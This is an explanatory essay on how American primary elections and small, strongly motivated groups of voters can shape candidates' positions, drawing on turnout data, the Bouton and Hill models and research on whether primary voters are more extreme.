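# Primary elections, motivated minorities and candidates' positions on emerging technology

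## How American primary elections work and who votes in them

In a primary election, voters choose a party's candidate for the general election. In most democracies, party members, committees or leaders make that choice. Kamarck, Podkul and Zeppos (2017) point out in *Political polarization and voters in the 2016 congressional primaries* that the United States is one of the few countries that let voters choose.

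Far fewer people vote in primaries than in general elections, and in most congressional districts one party is so dominant that its primary settles who will hold the seat. A small group of voters who care strongly about one issue may therefore be able to make a position on it politically damaging within a party, even while most voters give the issue little thought. Emerging technologies are a good place to look for this effect, because candidates often have to take a side on cryptocurrency, data centres or the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) before most voters have formed a settled view.

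### The rules

Each state has its own primary rules. In a closed primary, only voters registered with the party may take part. A semi-closed primary also admits voters who belong to no party. An open primary admits any registered voter, who picks one party's ballot. Texas does not register voters by party, so Texans "swarm toward the party" with the more interesting race, according to a commentator quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats see momentum push as voters double primary turnout* (2026). In its brief *Primary season will decide Congress before most Americans vote*, Unite America, a group that campaigns for nonpartisan primaries, counts 16.5 million independents shut out by closed primaries in 16 states.

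A few states have replaced party ballots with an all-party primary, in which all candidates appear on one ballot, any registered voter may take part, and the top finishers advance to the general election regardless of party. Two candidates advance in California and four in Alaska.

Primary rules can matter a great deal to a politician at odds with the party. Senators Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, both Republicans, voted to convict Donald Trump at his 2021 impeachment trial. According to NPR's *How single-party primary elections are reshaping Congress* (2026), Alaska had adopted its top-four system by 2022, and Murkowski narrowly won re-election that year. Louisiana had long put all Senate candidates on one ballot, but its legislature adopted a semi-closed primary for 2026. This kept registered Democrats from crossing over to help Cassidy, who finished third with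 roughly 25% of the vote. These two cases cannot isolate the effect of the rules, since Trump had also recruited an opponent for Cassidy. John Opdycke, who heads the reform group Open Primaries, told NPR it was a misperception that open or nonpartisan systems always lead to more moderate candidates.

In most states the candidate with the most votes wins the nomination, even without a majority. Ballotpedia (2026), an online encyclopedia of American elections, lists three sitting House members who lost in 2026 to a challenger with less than half the vote. In Colorado's 1st district, Melat Kiros beat Representative Diana DeGette by 49.3% to 43.5% in a field of three. Texas and some other states hold a runoff between the top two when nobody wins a majority. The margin can change greatly between rounds. In Texas's 18th district, Christian Menefee led Al Green by 46.0% to 44.2% in March and won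 the May runoff by 69.3% to 30.7%.

Crowded fields can also produce unintended results under all-party rules. LaRose and Thorington (2026), in *State Reps. Pat Moore, Gabe Firment advance to 5th District runoff*, reported that so many Republicans from the Monroe area ran in Louisiana's 5th district in November 2026 that Pat Moore, a Democrat from Monroe, and Gabe Firment, a Republican from another part of the state, took the top two places.

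States choose their own primary dates, normally between March and September. By the second week of June 2026, 26 states had held their congressional primaries, according to Roll Call's *6 takeaways halfway through primary season* (2026).

Presidential primaries also go state by state, but all the states are voting in the same contest. Candidates collect delegates to a national party convention, and those who do badly in the first states usually drop out. Kamarck and colleagues note that New Hampshire, traditionally the first state to hold a primary, nearly always has very high turnout, while voters later in the spring often find the race already over and have little reason to take part. A presidential nomination therefore depends heavily on who votes in a few early states.

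### Turnout

In 2022, 21.3% of eligible voters cast ballots in the primaries, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Nearly 80% of Eligible Voters Don't Participate in Primaries*. In that autumn's general election, 45.1% voted in House races, according to the Pew Research Center. The primary figure combines both parties. If those voters split evenly between the parties, about one eligible voter in ten would vote in each party's primary, and a candidate who won a crowded field with 40% of the vote would have the support of about 4% of eligible voters.

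In 2020 Lauren Boebert unseated a five-term Republican congressman from Colorado by 9,761 votes in a primary that drew 19% of the district's eligible voters, according to Unite America's *The Primary Problem Report*.

Primary turnout in 2026 varied widely by state and party. With counting nearly complete, ABC15's *Arizona primary turnout in 2026 on track to be lowest rate* (2026) put the state's turnout at about 26%, the lowest since 2008. The Idaho Capital Sun's *About 30% of Idaho voters turned out for 2026 primary election* (2026) reports that 30.3% of registered voters took part, a share that would be lower if measured against all eligible voters. AP's *Democratic primary turnout soared in some states* (2026) reports 1.5 million Democratic voters in Michigan, a midterm record for the state, and nearly 800,000 in Wisconsin, the most for a midterm in more than 20 years. Competitive races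 drove part of the increase, and Republican turnout in Michigan stayed close to its usual level. A motivated group therefore faces a much larger electorate in a prominent Senate primary than in a quiet House one.

Primary voters are older than the general electorate. Kamarck and colleagues used exit polls of 9,201 voters in 20 House districts with contested primaries in 2016 and found that 60% were over 50, compared with 46% in the national general election exit polls. A presidential race on the same ballot brought in more young voters. People under 30 made up 17.8% of Democratic primary voters where there was a presidential race and 7.7% where there was not. Independents were 39% of the voting-age population but 11% of the voters in the primaries that decided House seats in 2024, according to Cerrone (2026), in *Primary Voters Elect Most of Congress. They're Not Like Most Americans*, a Unite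 America brief. Political scientists disagree about whether primary voters also hold different views from the rest of their own party.

### Safe seats

A safe seat is one that a single party is almost sure to win in the general election, so its primary is the real contest. More than 90% of House seats are now relatively safe, NPR reports, though the share depends on how safety is measured. FairVote, an electoral reform group, found that the winner was at least 10 points ahead or had no opponent in 84% of House races in 2024, according to IVN's *We Already Know Who Will Win 81% of US House Races*. Eighteen months before the 2026 election, FairVote classed 9% of seats as toss-ups.

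The number of competitive House seats has been falling for a long time. The Cook Political Report, which rates races, counted 164 competitive contests in 1998 and 90 in 2014, according to Kamarck and colleagues. More recently, several states redrew their districts mid-decade, ahead of the 2026 election. David Wasserman, Cook's senior elections analyst, told Lopez (2026) in *Only a fraction of House seats are competitive* that this had "eviscerated the competitive range of districts".

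Unite America calculates that 7% of voting-age Americans (18.1 million of 260 million) effectively elected 87% of the House in 2024, compared with 8% electing 83% in 2022. The calculation counts only votes in the primaries that settled a seat and divides them by all adults, including non-citizens. This makes the percentage about as small as it can be, but it is still true that a small minority of adults decides most House seats.

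Some primaries that effectively decide a seat are uncontested. According to Unite America's *Crowning Congress*, voters in more than a third of House districts in 2026 had no practical way to replace their representative in either the primary or the general election. Voters in those districts could influence their representative only through the possibility of a future opponent.

### How often incumbents lose

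A primary challenge is an attempt to win the nomination from a sitting officeholder of the same party, and it usually fails. Kondik (2026), in *It Wouldn't Take Much for 2026 to be a Big Year*, found that more than 98% of House members who sought renomination won it over the 40 election cycles from 1946 to 2024. An average of 6.5 members lost per cycle, and the median was 5. The record was 19 in 1992, a redistricting year with a House banking scandal.

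By that standard, 2026 was a bad year for incumbents. NPR's *A tumultuous congressional primary season closes with record departures and defeats* (2026) counts 13 who lost: 11 House members and two senators, Cassidy and John Cornyn of Texas. Ballotpedia lists the same 11 House members, seven Democrats and four Republicans, while National Journal's *Measuring the anti-incumbent wave* (2026) puts the House total at 12 and adds a governor. All three counts came before Louisiana's House primaries, which the state had delayed until November 3 after redistricting. Four incumbents kept their seats there and two districts went to runoffs, according to WBRZ's *Incumbents keep 4 Congressional seats, two districts headed to run-off elections* (2026). Since about 60 of the 435 House members were retiring or seeking another office, 11 defeats are roughly 3% of those who ran again.

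The incumbents lost for different reasons. Redistricting set Green against Menefee, another sitting Democrat, and split the base of Andy Ogles in Tennessee. Cory Mills of Florida faced a House ethics investigation. John Larson of Connecticut, aged 78, lost to a 47-year-old who campaigned on generational change, and Thomas Massie of Kentucky lost to a challenger Trump had endorsed. None of these five defeats can be explained by a position on one policy issue, so the total is weak evidence of how much any single-issue group achieved.

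Primaries now remove more incumbent state legislators than general elections do. In 2024, 169 lost in primaries and 134 in general elections, according to Ballotpedia's *Incumbents defeated in state legislative elections, 2024*. Members of Congress fear primary challenges more than the odds seem to warrant.

### The median voter, and what a second electorate changes

The usual baseline for predicting candidates' positions is the median voter model, which the economist Anthony Downs made famous in the 1950s. In this model, each voter has a preferred policy on a scale from 0 to 100, and the median voter has half the electorate on either side. If two candidates compete, everyone votes for the nearer one, and both candidates care only about winning, then both move towards the median. This is because a candidate further from the median loses to one who is closer.

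Now the party's own voters choose first. In the diagram below, the district leans towards the low end of the scale, and its dominant party leans further that way.

```
ONE ELECTION
  whole district votes (median 40)   ->  both candidates move to 40

TWO ELECTIONS
  1. party's primary (median 30)     ->  nominee stands at 30
  2. whole district (median 40)      ->  nominee at 30 beats

the other party's nominee at 70
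```

A candidate at 40 would beat the one at 30 if the whole district chose between them, but loses to that candidate in the primary. In the general election, the district's median voter, at 40, chooses the candidate at 30 over the one at 70 because 30 is nearer. This can happen even if primary voters are not extreme by their party's standards, as long as the party's middle differs from the district's. It does require the other party to nominate someone far from the median voter, because a rival at 45 would win the seat. Real voters' loyalty to their party makes such an upset harder than the model implies.

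Candidates also move away from the political center for reasons unrelated to primary voters. Burden and Kim, in *Differing Voter Criteria and Primary Polarization*, mention candidates' own policy commitments and their need for donors' money and activists' work on campaigns.

A more important limit here is that the model places voters on a single scale and counts them equally, whereas real voters choose on many issues at once and care about some more than others. Salience is how much an issue is on voters' minds compared with other issues. Intensity is how much weight a voter gives an issue when choosing a candidate, whichever side the voter is on. An issue can have low salience nationally but high intensity for a few people. A motivated minority is a group of less than half the electorate that cares enough about an issue to vote, donate or campaign on it.

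Their pressure can work in two ways. Adjustment means that a politician changes position, and replacement means that voters nominate someone else.

### The argument in six premises

The claim that a motivated minority can make a position costly through primaries rests on six premises.

1. Few people vote in primaries. The turnout figures bear this out for most congressional contests, though much less for an early presidential primary.
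2. Voters who care about the issue carry more weight there. Low turnout alone does not guarantee this. If they stay at home at the same rate as everyone else, their share of the vote is the same as in November.
3. They know the candidates' positions. In a general election the party label gives a rough guide, but in a party primary every candidate has the same label.
4. They vote on those positions, and not on age, scandal, an endorsement or some other issue that they care about more.
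5. Candidates adjust, or primary voters replace them. Adjustment can come before any vote, when an officeholder changes position to keep a challenger out of the race, so a lack of defeats does not refute this premise.
6. The general election does not undo the effect. In a safe seat it rarely can, but there are exceptions: Murkowski lost the Republican primary in 2010 and kept the Senate seat as a write-in candidate, whose name voters had to add to the ballot by hand. The premise is shakier for a presidential nominee, who must go on to win a competitive national election.

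## Why a small group that cares strongly can outweigh a larger group that cares little

Agreeing with a voter helps a candidate only if it affects how that person votes. Suppose 90% of a district's voters favour a policy but hardly any of them choose a candidate because of it, while the other 10% oppose it and vote on little else. A candidate can then gain votes by siding with the 10%. This can happen in any election, not only a primary.

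### Intensity, extremity and salience

An opinion is extreme when it is far from the middle of the range. A voter who wants to ban every privately owned handgun in America holds an extreme opinion, but candidates can safely ignore it if that voter chooses between them based on the economy.

A hunter who wants gun laws left as they are holds a moderate opinion. If the hunter votes against anyone who would change those laws, the opinion is also intense, and a candidate in a close race has to take it into account. Political scientist Seth Hill uses "intensity" in this sense in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (2022).

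How much voters care about an issue can change while their opinions on it stay the same. The Washington Examiner's *Abortion likely won't motivate voters in 2026* reports that, in surveys by the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), the share of Democrats who called abortion critical to their choice of candidate fell from 55% in 2024 to 36% in 2025. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who call themselves pro-choice has barely changed since 2022 and stood at 53% in 2026.

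Researchers do not all use "intensity" and "salience" in the same way. Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023), in a review of Hill's book *Frustrated Majorities*, fault Hill for blurring the two. They mention voters who feel strongly about abortion but care more about the economy when they vote. They would call these voters' opinion on abortion intense, but it is not intense in Hill's sense, because a candidate who took the opposite position would risk losing few of their votes.

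### Gun control as the standard example

In December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls then showed 90% support for wider background checks on gun buyers. In April 2013 the Senate rejected the Manchin-Toomey amendment, which would have strengthened the checks. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) quotes President Obama's explanation that the opponents "make sure to stay focused on this one issue during election time".

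Surveys from that period partly support Obama. Gallup's *Quarter of U.S. Voters Say Candidate Must Share View on Guns* reports that in 2015, 26% of registered voters said they would vote only for a candidate who shared their views on gun control, about double the share in the year after the 1999 Columbine school shooting. The figure was 40% among people who wanted looser gun laws and 21% among those who wanted stricter ones, according to Gallup numbers that the conservative news site Townhall quoted.

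A two-to-one ratio is not enough to explain the outcome. If 90% of voters favour a measure and 10% oppose it, each opponent must care nine times as much as each supporter for the two sides to carry equal weight. Perhaps many supporters of stricter laws who called guns a deciding issue would not have voted on that basis. The Senate's rules also helped the opponents, because the amendment needed 60 of 100 votes.

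The difference in intensity between the two sides of the gun debate may since have disappeared. In PRRI's *Who Thinks Their Freedoms to Buy or Own a Gun Are Restricted*, 64% of Americans favoured stricter gun laws in 2023, and 41% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats said they would vote only for a candidate who shared their view on guns. The voting figures do not settle how the two sides compare, because they are split by party and many Republicans favour stricter laws. But they give reason to doubt that gun-rights supporters are still the only voters who make the issue a condition of their support.

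### When a politician gives way

In *Guns, Environment, and Abortion*, Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2018) model a politician who faces a determined minority. The politician serves a two-period term, voting on one bill on the issue in each period, and then stands for re-election. Voters fall into three groups: a minority *p* that wants the bill to pass, a minority *a* that wants it to fail, and everyone else. Each group makes up a share *n* of the electorate and has an intensity α. The model sets everyone else's intensity to zero, assuming it is tiny compared with either minority's.

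The net strength of the minority that supports the bill is then:

```
Δ = n_p·α_p − n_a·α_a
```

Voters also weigh their own political leanings and the politician's general popularity, so no group votes as a bloc. With a higher α, the politician's vote on the bill sways more of the group's members.

Many voters never learn how a politician voted on a bill, so the model includes χ, the chance that a voter knows. χ is higher for a vote in the second period (χ₂) than for one in the first (χ₁), because people know more about recent events. A vote for the bill in either period changes the politician's chance of re-election in proportion to χ·Δ.

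Now take a politician who personally opposes the bill when Δ is positive. Let *k* stand for the personal cost of voting for it, measured on the same scale as the electoral gain. The cost is larger for a politician who cares more about policy relative to re-election. If *k* is the same in both periods, the politician votes against personal preference only near the election when:

```
χ₁·Δ < k < χ₂·Δ
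```

The electoral gain is then large enough to matter late in the term but not early on. The numbers in this table are illustrative and assume an opposing minority of 4% of the electorate, an intensity of 5 for both minorities, χ₁ = 0.3, χ₂ = 0.8 and *k* = 0.06.

| Share of voters who want the bill | Δ | Early gain (χ₁·Δ) | Late gain (χ₂·Δ) | How the politician votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.04 | Against the bill both times |
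| 6% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.08 | Against it early, for it late |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.24 | For the bill both times |

Election timing therefore matters only when the minority is of middling size. A smaller one never sways the politician, and a larger one does so from the start of the term. If the two minorities are equally strong, Δ is zero and the politician follows personal preference. A retiring politician does the same because they are not seeking re-election.

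The formula omits the majority's opinion because it sets the majority's intensity to zero. If the majority cares even slightly, its size matters again. A 90% majority with an intensity of 0.5 would contribute 0.45, more than the 0.30 from a 6% minority with an intensity of 5. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether most voters are indifferent or merely less concerned, and polls that measure only which side people are on cannot show this.

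### The test on US senators

Senators serve six-year terms, and a third of them face election every two years, so on any vote some are close to an election and others are years away from one. Bouton and colleagues used this difference to test the model. They took lists of votes from three campaign groups: Gun Owners of America, the League of Conservation Voters and the National Right to Life Committee. The 2018 version of the study covers votes up to 2012: 14 on guns from 1994, 397 on the environment from 1971 and 51 on abortion from 1997.

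The economists used party to estimate each senator's personal preferences, which the model requires. They assumed that gun-rights voters outweigh gun-control voters, that environmental voters outweigh their opponents, and that the two sides on abortion are about equal. On these assumptions, as an election nears, Democrats should become more pro-gun, Republicans should become more pro-environment, and neither party should move on abortion.

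The results fit this pattern. Democrats within two years of an election sided with gun-rights groups more often than Democrats earlier in their terms, by 7.0 to 8.5 percentage points. When the economists compared each senator only with that senator's other votes, the difference was about 10 points. Tom Harkin of Iowa, for example, voted pro-gun once in 11 votes. That vote was in 2008, and it was the only one of the 11 in the last two years of his term.

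Republican senators were 1.7 to 2.2 percentage points more likely to vote for environmental measures near an election, and neither party's senators changed how they voted on abortion. The shifts were small compared with the usual gap between the parties. Republicans were about 42 points more likely than Democrats to vote pro-gun, and the shift near elections closed between a sixth and a fifth of that gap. On the environment, it closed about a twentieth.

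Bouton and colleagues found no significant shift among senators who were retiring or who held safe seats, defined as those with a last margin of victory in the top tenth. They also found an effect only where the minority was of middling size, which they measured by each state's subscriptions to gun magazines and membership of Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club. Democrats shifted on guns in states with a moderate number of subscribers, but not in states with very few or very many.

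The environmental result is based on far more votes than the gun result, but the effect is much smaller. Three of the four estimates behind the 7.0 to 8.5 range are significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard. The estimate for Democrats in safe seats is so imprecise that their shift could be as large as the one among other Democrats. Campaign groups also chose which votes to list and may have picked those on which they had pressed hardest, so the average effect across all votes on an issue could be smaller.

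Donations are a rival explanation, since campaign groups also give money to politicians. Bouton and colleagues reply that the three issues attract little money. Contributions linked to them came to around 1.5% of those from finance and insurance, and about 3% of those linked to health.

### From general elections to primaries

The study examines only general elections. Its findings do not carry over directly to primaries, because the senators moved towards voters who mostly support the other party. A Democrat who votes pro-gun before a general election is appealing to gun owners across the whole state. A Democratic primary would have fewer gun-rights voters and more gun-control voters, so the same formula could push the senator towards gun control.

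The politics of abortion change even more in a primary. Opposing minorities of similar size can cancel each other out across a state, but each belongs mostly to one party. In a party's primary, one side may therefore face almost no organised opposition, as happened on abortion among Democrats.

The formula can still help if *n* refers to shares of primary voters. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district's general election and 60,000 vote in the dominant party's primary. Among them are 6,000 people who vote in both elections and decide on one issue alone. Without that issue, they would split evenly between two candidates. If they all back the same candidate, that candidate gains 3,000 votes and the rival loses 3,000, so the margin changes by 6,000 votes. That is 2 percentage points in the general election and 10 in the primary.

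| Election | Single-issue voters who take part | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| General election, 300,000 voters | 6,000 | 2.0 points |
| Primary, 60,000 voters | 6,000 | 10.0 points |
| Same primary, with a group on the other side | 6,000 against 4,000 | 3.3 points |
| Same primary, half the group votes in the other party's primary | 3,000 | 5.0 points |
| Same primary, the group turns out at the average rate | 1,200 | 2.0 points |

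An opposing group of 4,000 would cut a 6,000-vote advantage to 2,000. Melat Kiros beat Representative Diana DeGette by 5.8 points in Colorado's 1st district, so a 10-point swing could have reversed the result, but a swing a third as large, 3.3 points, could not have.

Turnout has just as large an effect. In this example, one general election voter in five takes part in the dominant party's primary. If the single-issue voters turn out at that rate, 1,200 of them vote and the change in the margin falls from 10 points to 2, the same as in November. The 10-point change therefore depends on every member of the group being eligible for the same party's primary and voting in it.

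The example also assumes that the group would otherwise split evenly. If 4,200 of the 6,000 already preferred the candidate who agrees with them, uniting the group would add only 6 points to that candidate's margin. A bloc is more valuable in a crowded field. If a candidate can win with 40% of 60,000 votes, a united group of 6,000 would supply a quarter of the 24,000 needed.

### How many voters care that much

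The political scientist Philip Converse used the term "issue public" for voters who have firm views on a particular topic. The idea softened the bleak picture of voters as having few stable opinions on policy, since someone who knows little about politics in general may know a lot about one subject. Hill quotes a member of Congress who told the political scientist Richard Fenno, "There isn't one voter in 20,000 who knows my voting record", except for "that one thing that affects him". In the model, χ is close to zero for most voters but may be high within an issue public.

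According to Ryan and Ehlinger's *Issue Publics* (2023), issue publics exist but are smaller and more narrowly focused than earlier scholars supposed. Ryan and Ehlinger still conclude that researchers underrate how much opinions on issues matter in elections. A search for large blocs of voters who care about broad topics such as the environment could miss many small groups that each follow something specific.

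Most voters do not describe themselves as single-issue voters. In Verasight's *2025 APSA Omnibus Survey* (2025), 5% of 1,000 adults said they usually decide on one issue, 37% said they sometimes do and 58% said they weigh several issues together. The share who usually decide on one issue was 4% among Democrats and 7% among Republicans. If the 5% held among 300,000 general election voters, 15,000 of them would be single-issue voters, counting all issues. The 6,000 in the example would be two-fifths of that total, which is unusually large for one issue. The 37% who sometimes decide on one issue are a much larger group, and a campaign could recruit from them when its issue is in the news.

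These numbers are hard to reconcile with Gallup's. In 2024, 32% of registered voters said they would vote only for a candidate who shared their views on abortion, and in 2017 about a quarter said the same about guns. Many of these people are probably not single-issue voters in practice. A Democrat who insists on a candidate who shares their view on guns will usually find that the Democratic nominee does, and so won't have to choose between the party and the issue.

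Such a voter also has no effect in a primary unless the candidates differ on the issue, which is more likely when the issue is new than when the party settled it long ago.

For *Municipal Issue Publics*, Vanhooren, Lucas and Breux surveyed more than 6,000 Canadians in 2025. They found that 45% could name a local issue they cared deeply about, and identified 32 separate issue publics, or groups of people who care about the same issue, on subjects from housing to snow removal. If each person named one issue, the average issue public would contain about 1.4% of respondents. These findings may not apply to American congressional districts, and people who care deeply about an issue don't necessarily vote on it.

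National concern is just as scattered. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* reports that inflation was the most common answer when Americans were asked to name the single most important problem facing the country, but only 6.1% to 7.5% of respondents named it. Climate change, immigration, crime and healthcare each drew about 1% to 3%. An issue that 2% of people name can therefore rank among the public's leading concerns.

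### How candidates learn who cares

Bouton and colleagues assume that politicians know how strong each minority is. In practice, voters who care only a little have reason to claim they care deeply, because candidates who believe them will give them more of what they want. Hill's theory starts from this problem. Voters who care a great deal show it by doing things that would not be worth the trouble for someone who cared less, such as canvassing, attending public meetings, or giving money they will miss.

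Hill's model has two candidates who want only votes, and three voters. Two of the voters want a policy and the third opposes it. Each voter's intensity, or how much they care about the policy, is either 1 or a number β greater than 2. The candidates know which side each voter is on but not their intensity. The voters choose how much costly action to take, the candidates observe this and announce their positions, and then the voters vote. Chance events also affect each vote, so a candidate can never be certain how anyone will vote.

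Candidates do best by adding up how much they believe the voters on each side care. They choose the minority's policy when they believe the one voter in the minority cares more than the other two combined. If β is 6, one intense opponent outweighs two mild supporters by 6 to 2. If either supporter is also intense, the majority wins by at least 7 to 6. Δ is the same kind of sum, but Hill also counts a majority that cares a little.

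The action must be burdensome enough to keep mild voters from imitating intense ones. Suppose that one voter opposes two supporters, each voter has a 25% chance of being intense, and every intense voter acts. A mild opponent who pretended to be intense would win only when both supporters were mild, which happens with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. Winning is worth 1 to a mild voter and 6 to an intense one, so the expected benefit of pretending is about 0.56. A burden of that size deters a mild voter, but an intense one still gains about 2.8 (0.56 × 6 minus the burden). The minority wins only when its voter is intense and both supporters are mild, a chance of about 14%.

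When intense voters are rare, with a probability below about 29%, the model also has a stable outcome in which only the minority ever acts. The majority usually wins without effort, so even its intense members stay at home. Candidates could easily mistake this inaction for indifference. When intense voters are common, part of the majority may act while the rest rely on them.

Hill argues that politicians who side with an intense minority may be serving the public well. In the version where every intense voter acts, costly action raises total welfare if β is above 5. The majority is always worse off, and the conclusion depends on adding up gains and losses across people.

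A weakness of the theory is that it has just three voters. In a real electorate, one person's letter or donation makes almost no difference, so even people who care intensely have reason to leave the work to others. Hill deals with this by assuming that candidates regard a group as intense only if all its members act, but no large group meets that standard. Organisations that mobilise voters are a more realistic solution, since they can combine many small efforts into one that candidates can see.

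Hill (2022) applies the theory to American politics in *Politicians Side with Intense Minorities*, a chapter of the book. The chapter describes federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in the early 2000s, which a majority supported but federal policy restricted for most of the decade. President George W. Bush opposed wider funding on moral grounds and vetoed two bills to expand it, so his convictions explain part of this case as well. Hill also finds that opponents of new gun laws after Sandy Hook appear to have used costly action to signal how strongly they felt.

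Goidel and colleagues consider the model well built but doubt how well it applies. Candidates often misjudge what their voters want, and may find it easier to see who cares than what most people think. The reviewers also ask whether anyone can measure intensity well enough to predict when a minority will prevail, since otherwise the theory explains outcomes only after the fact. This is a serious problem for claims about new issues, which have no record of past votes.

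In *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie's Review*, Hill agrees that the model does not cover candidates who are unsure what voters want. Hill adds that even fully informed politicians sometimes side with an intense minority, and that politicians side with the majority when the minority is too small or cares too little.

The theory is also relevant to primaries, although Hill does not test it there. Voting in a primary takes more commitment than voting in a general election because primaries get less attention and many people do not know they are happening. High turnout among people who care about an issue would therefore help their candidate and show other politicians that these voters are willing to act.

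### Three cases

The politics of an issue depend on how the people who care about it relate to those who do not. Three such relationships recur in American politics.

Gun control after Sandy Hook is the clearest example of a committed minority outweighing a majority that cares less. A politician who sides with the minority gains its votes and loses few from the majority, as long as most voters care little about the issue. A shocking event or an opponent's advertising can make them care more and turn the position into a liability. In a competitive seat, a candidate who wins a primary this way has to defend an unpopular position in November.

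A motivated minority puts the most pressure on candidates, and is least likely to hurt a nominee in the general election, when a mild majority agrees with it. In the mid-2000s most Americans opposed gay marriage, and a Pew Research Center survey found that it was a make-or-break voting issue mainly for opponents. Supporters generally said that a candidate's position would not affect their vote, so a politician who sided with the opponents risked little with anyone else. The minority's influence is also hardest to study in this situation, because a politician who takes a position that both groups favour may be responding to the minority or may simply have read the polls.

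When an issue has a committed minority on each side, their influence depends on the difference in size between them, so even a large group may achieve little against another of similar size. Abortion is the usual example. The balance can also change. Bouton and colleagues treated the two sides as equal for the years up to 2012, but by 2024 Gallup found that 23% of registered voters were pro-choice and would vote only for a candidate who shared their view on abortion, compared with 8% who were pro-life and said the same.

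The strength of feeling on each side of an issue can differ from one election to another. Two minorities that balance each other in a general election may each face only voters with mild views in their own party's primary, which could push the parties' nominees further apart. The opposition may also be an industry with money to spend but few committed voters, so counting the voters on each side will not show how strong it is.

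## Whether primary voters think differently from the rest of their party

A motivated minority gains voting weight in a primary only if its members turn out at a higher rate than the rest of their party. Few researchers have directly compared these turnout rates. Most have asked whether primary voters hold more extreme opinions than other voters, and their answers differ partly because they compare primary voters with different groups.

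### Compared with whom?

Primary voters in either party differ from the electorate as a whole. For *Should Moving to the Middle Win Candidates Votes?*, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla asked about 6,000 registered voters to choose a liberal, middle or conservative position on a range of issues. About 84% of Democratic primary voters chose the liberal position on guns and 81% on the minimum wage, according to *Primary and General Electorates Are Very Different* (2026), a blog post about the survey. General election voters were far less liberal on most issues. Much of this gap is a matter of definition, according to the post, because most people who vote in Democratic primaries are Democrats.

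Majorities of primary voters and general election voters usually take the same side on an issue. *The Electoral Challenge of Balancing Primary and General Electorates* (Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong, 2023) uses a 2016 survey of 64,600 people to compare the general election voters in each senator's state with the primary voters of the senator's party on 21 issues. The two majorities agreed in 72% of cases. When they disagreed, the primary voters were the more united group 73% of the time.

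An argument about pressure inside a party requires comparing primary voters with people who support the same party in November but skip its primaries.

### Evidence that primary voters are more extreme

Jacobson (2012), in *The Electoral Origins of Polarized Politics*, used the 2010 Cooperative Congressional Election Study (CCES), a national survey of about 55,000 people. Respondents who said they had voted in congressional primaries had more polarised policy views than general election voters, though not dramatically so. Such self-reports tend to overstate turnout, but Jacobson argued that comparisons between the groups were still informative.

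Hill (2015), in *Institution of Nomination and the Policy Ideology of Primary Electorates*, used official records instead. State voter files show who voted in each election but not whom they voted for, and the 2010 and 2012 surveys matched respondents to those files. Hill combined each person's answers to 17 policy questions into one liberal-to-conservative score, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Hill then estimated the average score of three groups in each House district: everyone who voted in the general election, those who voted for the incumbent party's House candidate, and that party's primary voters.

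The primary electorate was further from the centre than the general electorate in every district, and further from the centre than the party's own House voters in almost every district.

Hill does not give an average gap between a party's primary voters and its general election supporters, but the regression results can be used to estimate one. Suppose that, in a state without closed primaries, a Republican's general election supporters have an average score of 0.8. Hill's formula gives the district's Republican primary voters an average of 0.79 + 0.30 × 0.8, or 1.03, which is 0.23 further right. If a Democrat's supporters average −0.8, the primary voters would average −0.99, which is 0.19 further left. Both gaps are about a fifth of a standard deviation.

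### Evidence that they are not

In *On the Representativeness of Primary Electorates*, Sides, Tausanovitch and colleagues (2020) also matched five surveys from 2008 to 2014 to voting records. They found that primary voters were similar to rank-and-file voters in their party in demographics and policy attitudes.

Their *Supplementary Appendix* (2017) shows how much the source of the turnout data matters. In a 2008 survey of 20,000 registered voters, 57% said they had voted in a primary, but turnout records confirmed only about 60% of those claims. The table gives the gap in support for each policy between a party's primary voters and its November-only voters, in percentage points. A positive number means primary voters were more supportive.

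| Policy | Democrats, by records | Democrats, by own report | Republicans, by records | Republicans, by own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest and deport illegal immigrants | −1 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Government health insurance | 4 | 13 | −7 | −2 |
| Leave Iraq immediately | −1 | 10 | −3 | 0 |
| Raise taxes on incomes over $200,000 | 0 | 19 | −11 | −1 |
| Abortion always legal | 6 | 5 | −1 | −3 |
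| Gay marriage | −2 | −2 | 2 | −4 |

Sides and colleagues argue that self-reports usually exaggerate the gap, and suggest that this partly explains why Jacobson's results differ from those of earlier studies. The Democratic figures and the Republican figure on deportation support this claim. But on taxes and health insurance, the records show a larger gap among Republicans than self-reports do. Republican primary voters were 11 points less likely than November-only Republicans to favour higher taxes on large incomes. They look somewhat more conservative on economic policy, though not on every issue.

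2008 was also an unusual year. Both parties had open presidential contests, and 48% of the survey's sample voted in a primary, so primary voters had less room to differ from everyone else. The other four surveys include two midterms, so the overall finding does not rest on 2008 alone.

### Why the two sides disagree

Burden and Kim consider the disagreement between Hill and Sides and colleagues unresolved. Some of it may be about how to describe a small gap. On Sides and colleagues' scale, people who called themselves liberal averaged −1.03 and those who called themselves very liberal averaged −1.30, a difference of 0.27. Hill's gap, on a similar scale, is slightly smaller. A gap of that size can look negligible in a national comparison and still appear in nearly every district.

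Hill's method may also make the gap look more uniform than it is. The 2010 survey included about 22,000 confirmed primary voters, or roughly 50 per House district with both parties combined, so Hill used a model that fills in thin local data with patterns from elsewhere. This tends to make a national gap appear in most districts. In the raw data, the gap was reversed in a few districts.

Hill also defined the two groups differently. Records in many states do not show which party's ballot a voter chose, so Hill counted only people registered with a party as its primary voters. This left out the 19% to 20% of primary voters who were independents or belonged to minor parties. But Hill's general election supporters include any independent who voted for the party's House candidate. This mismatch probably widens the gap between the groups' views.

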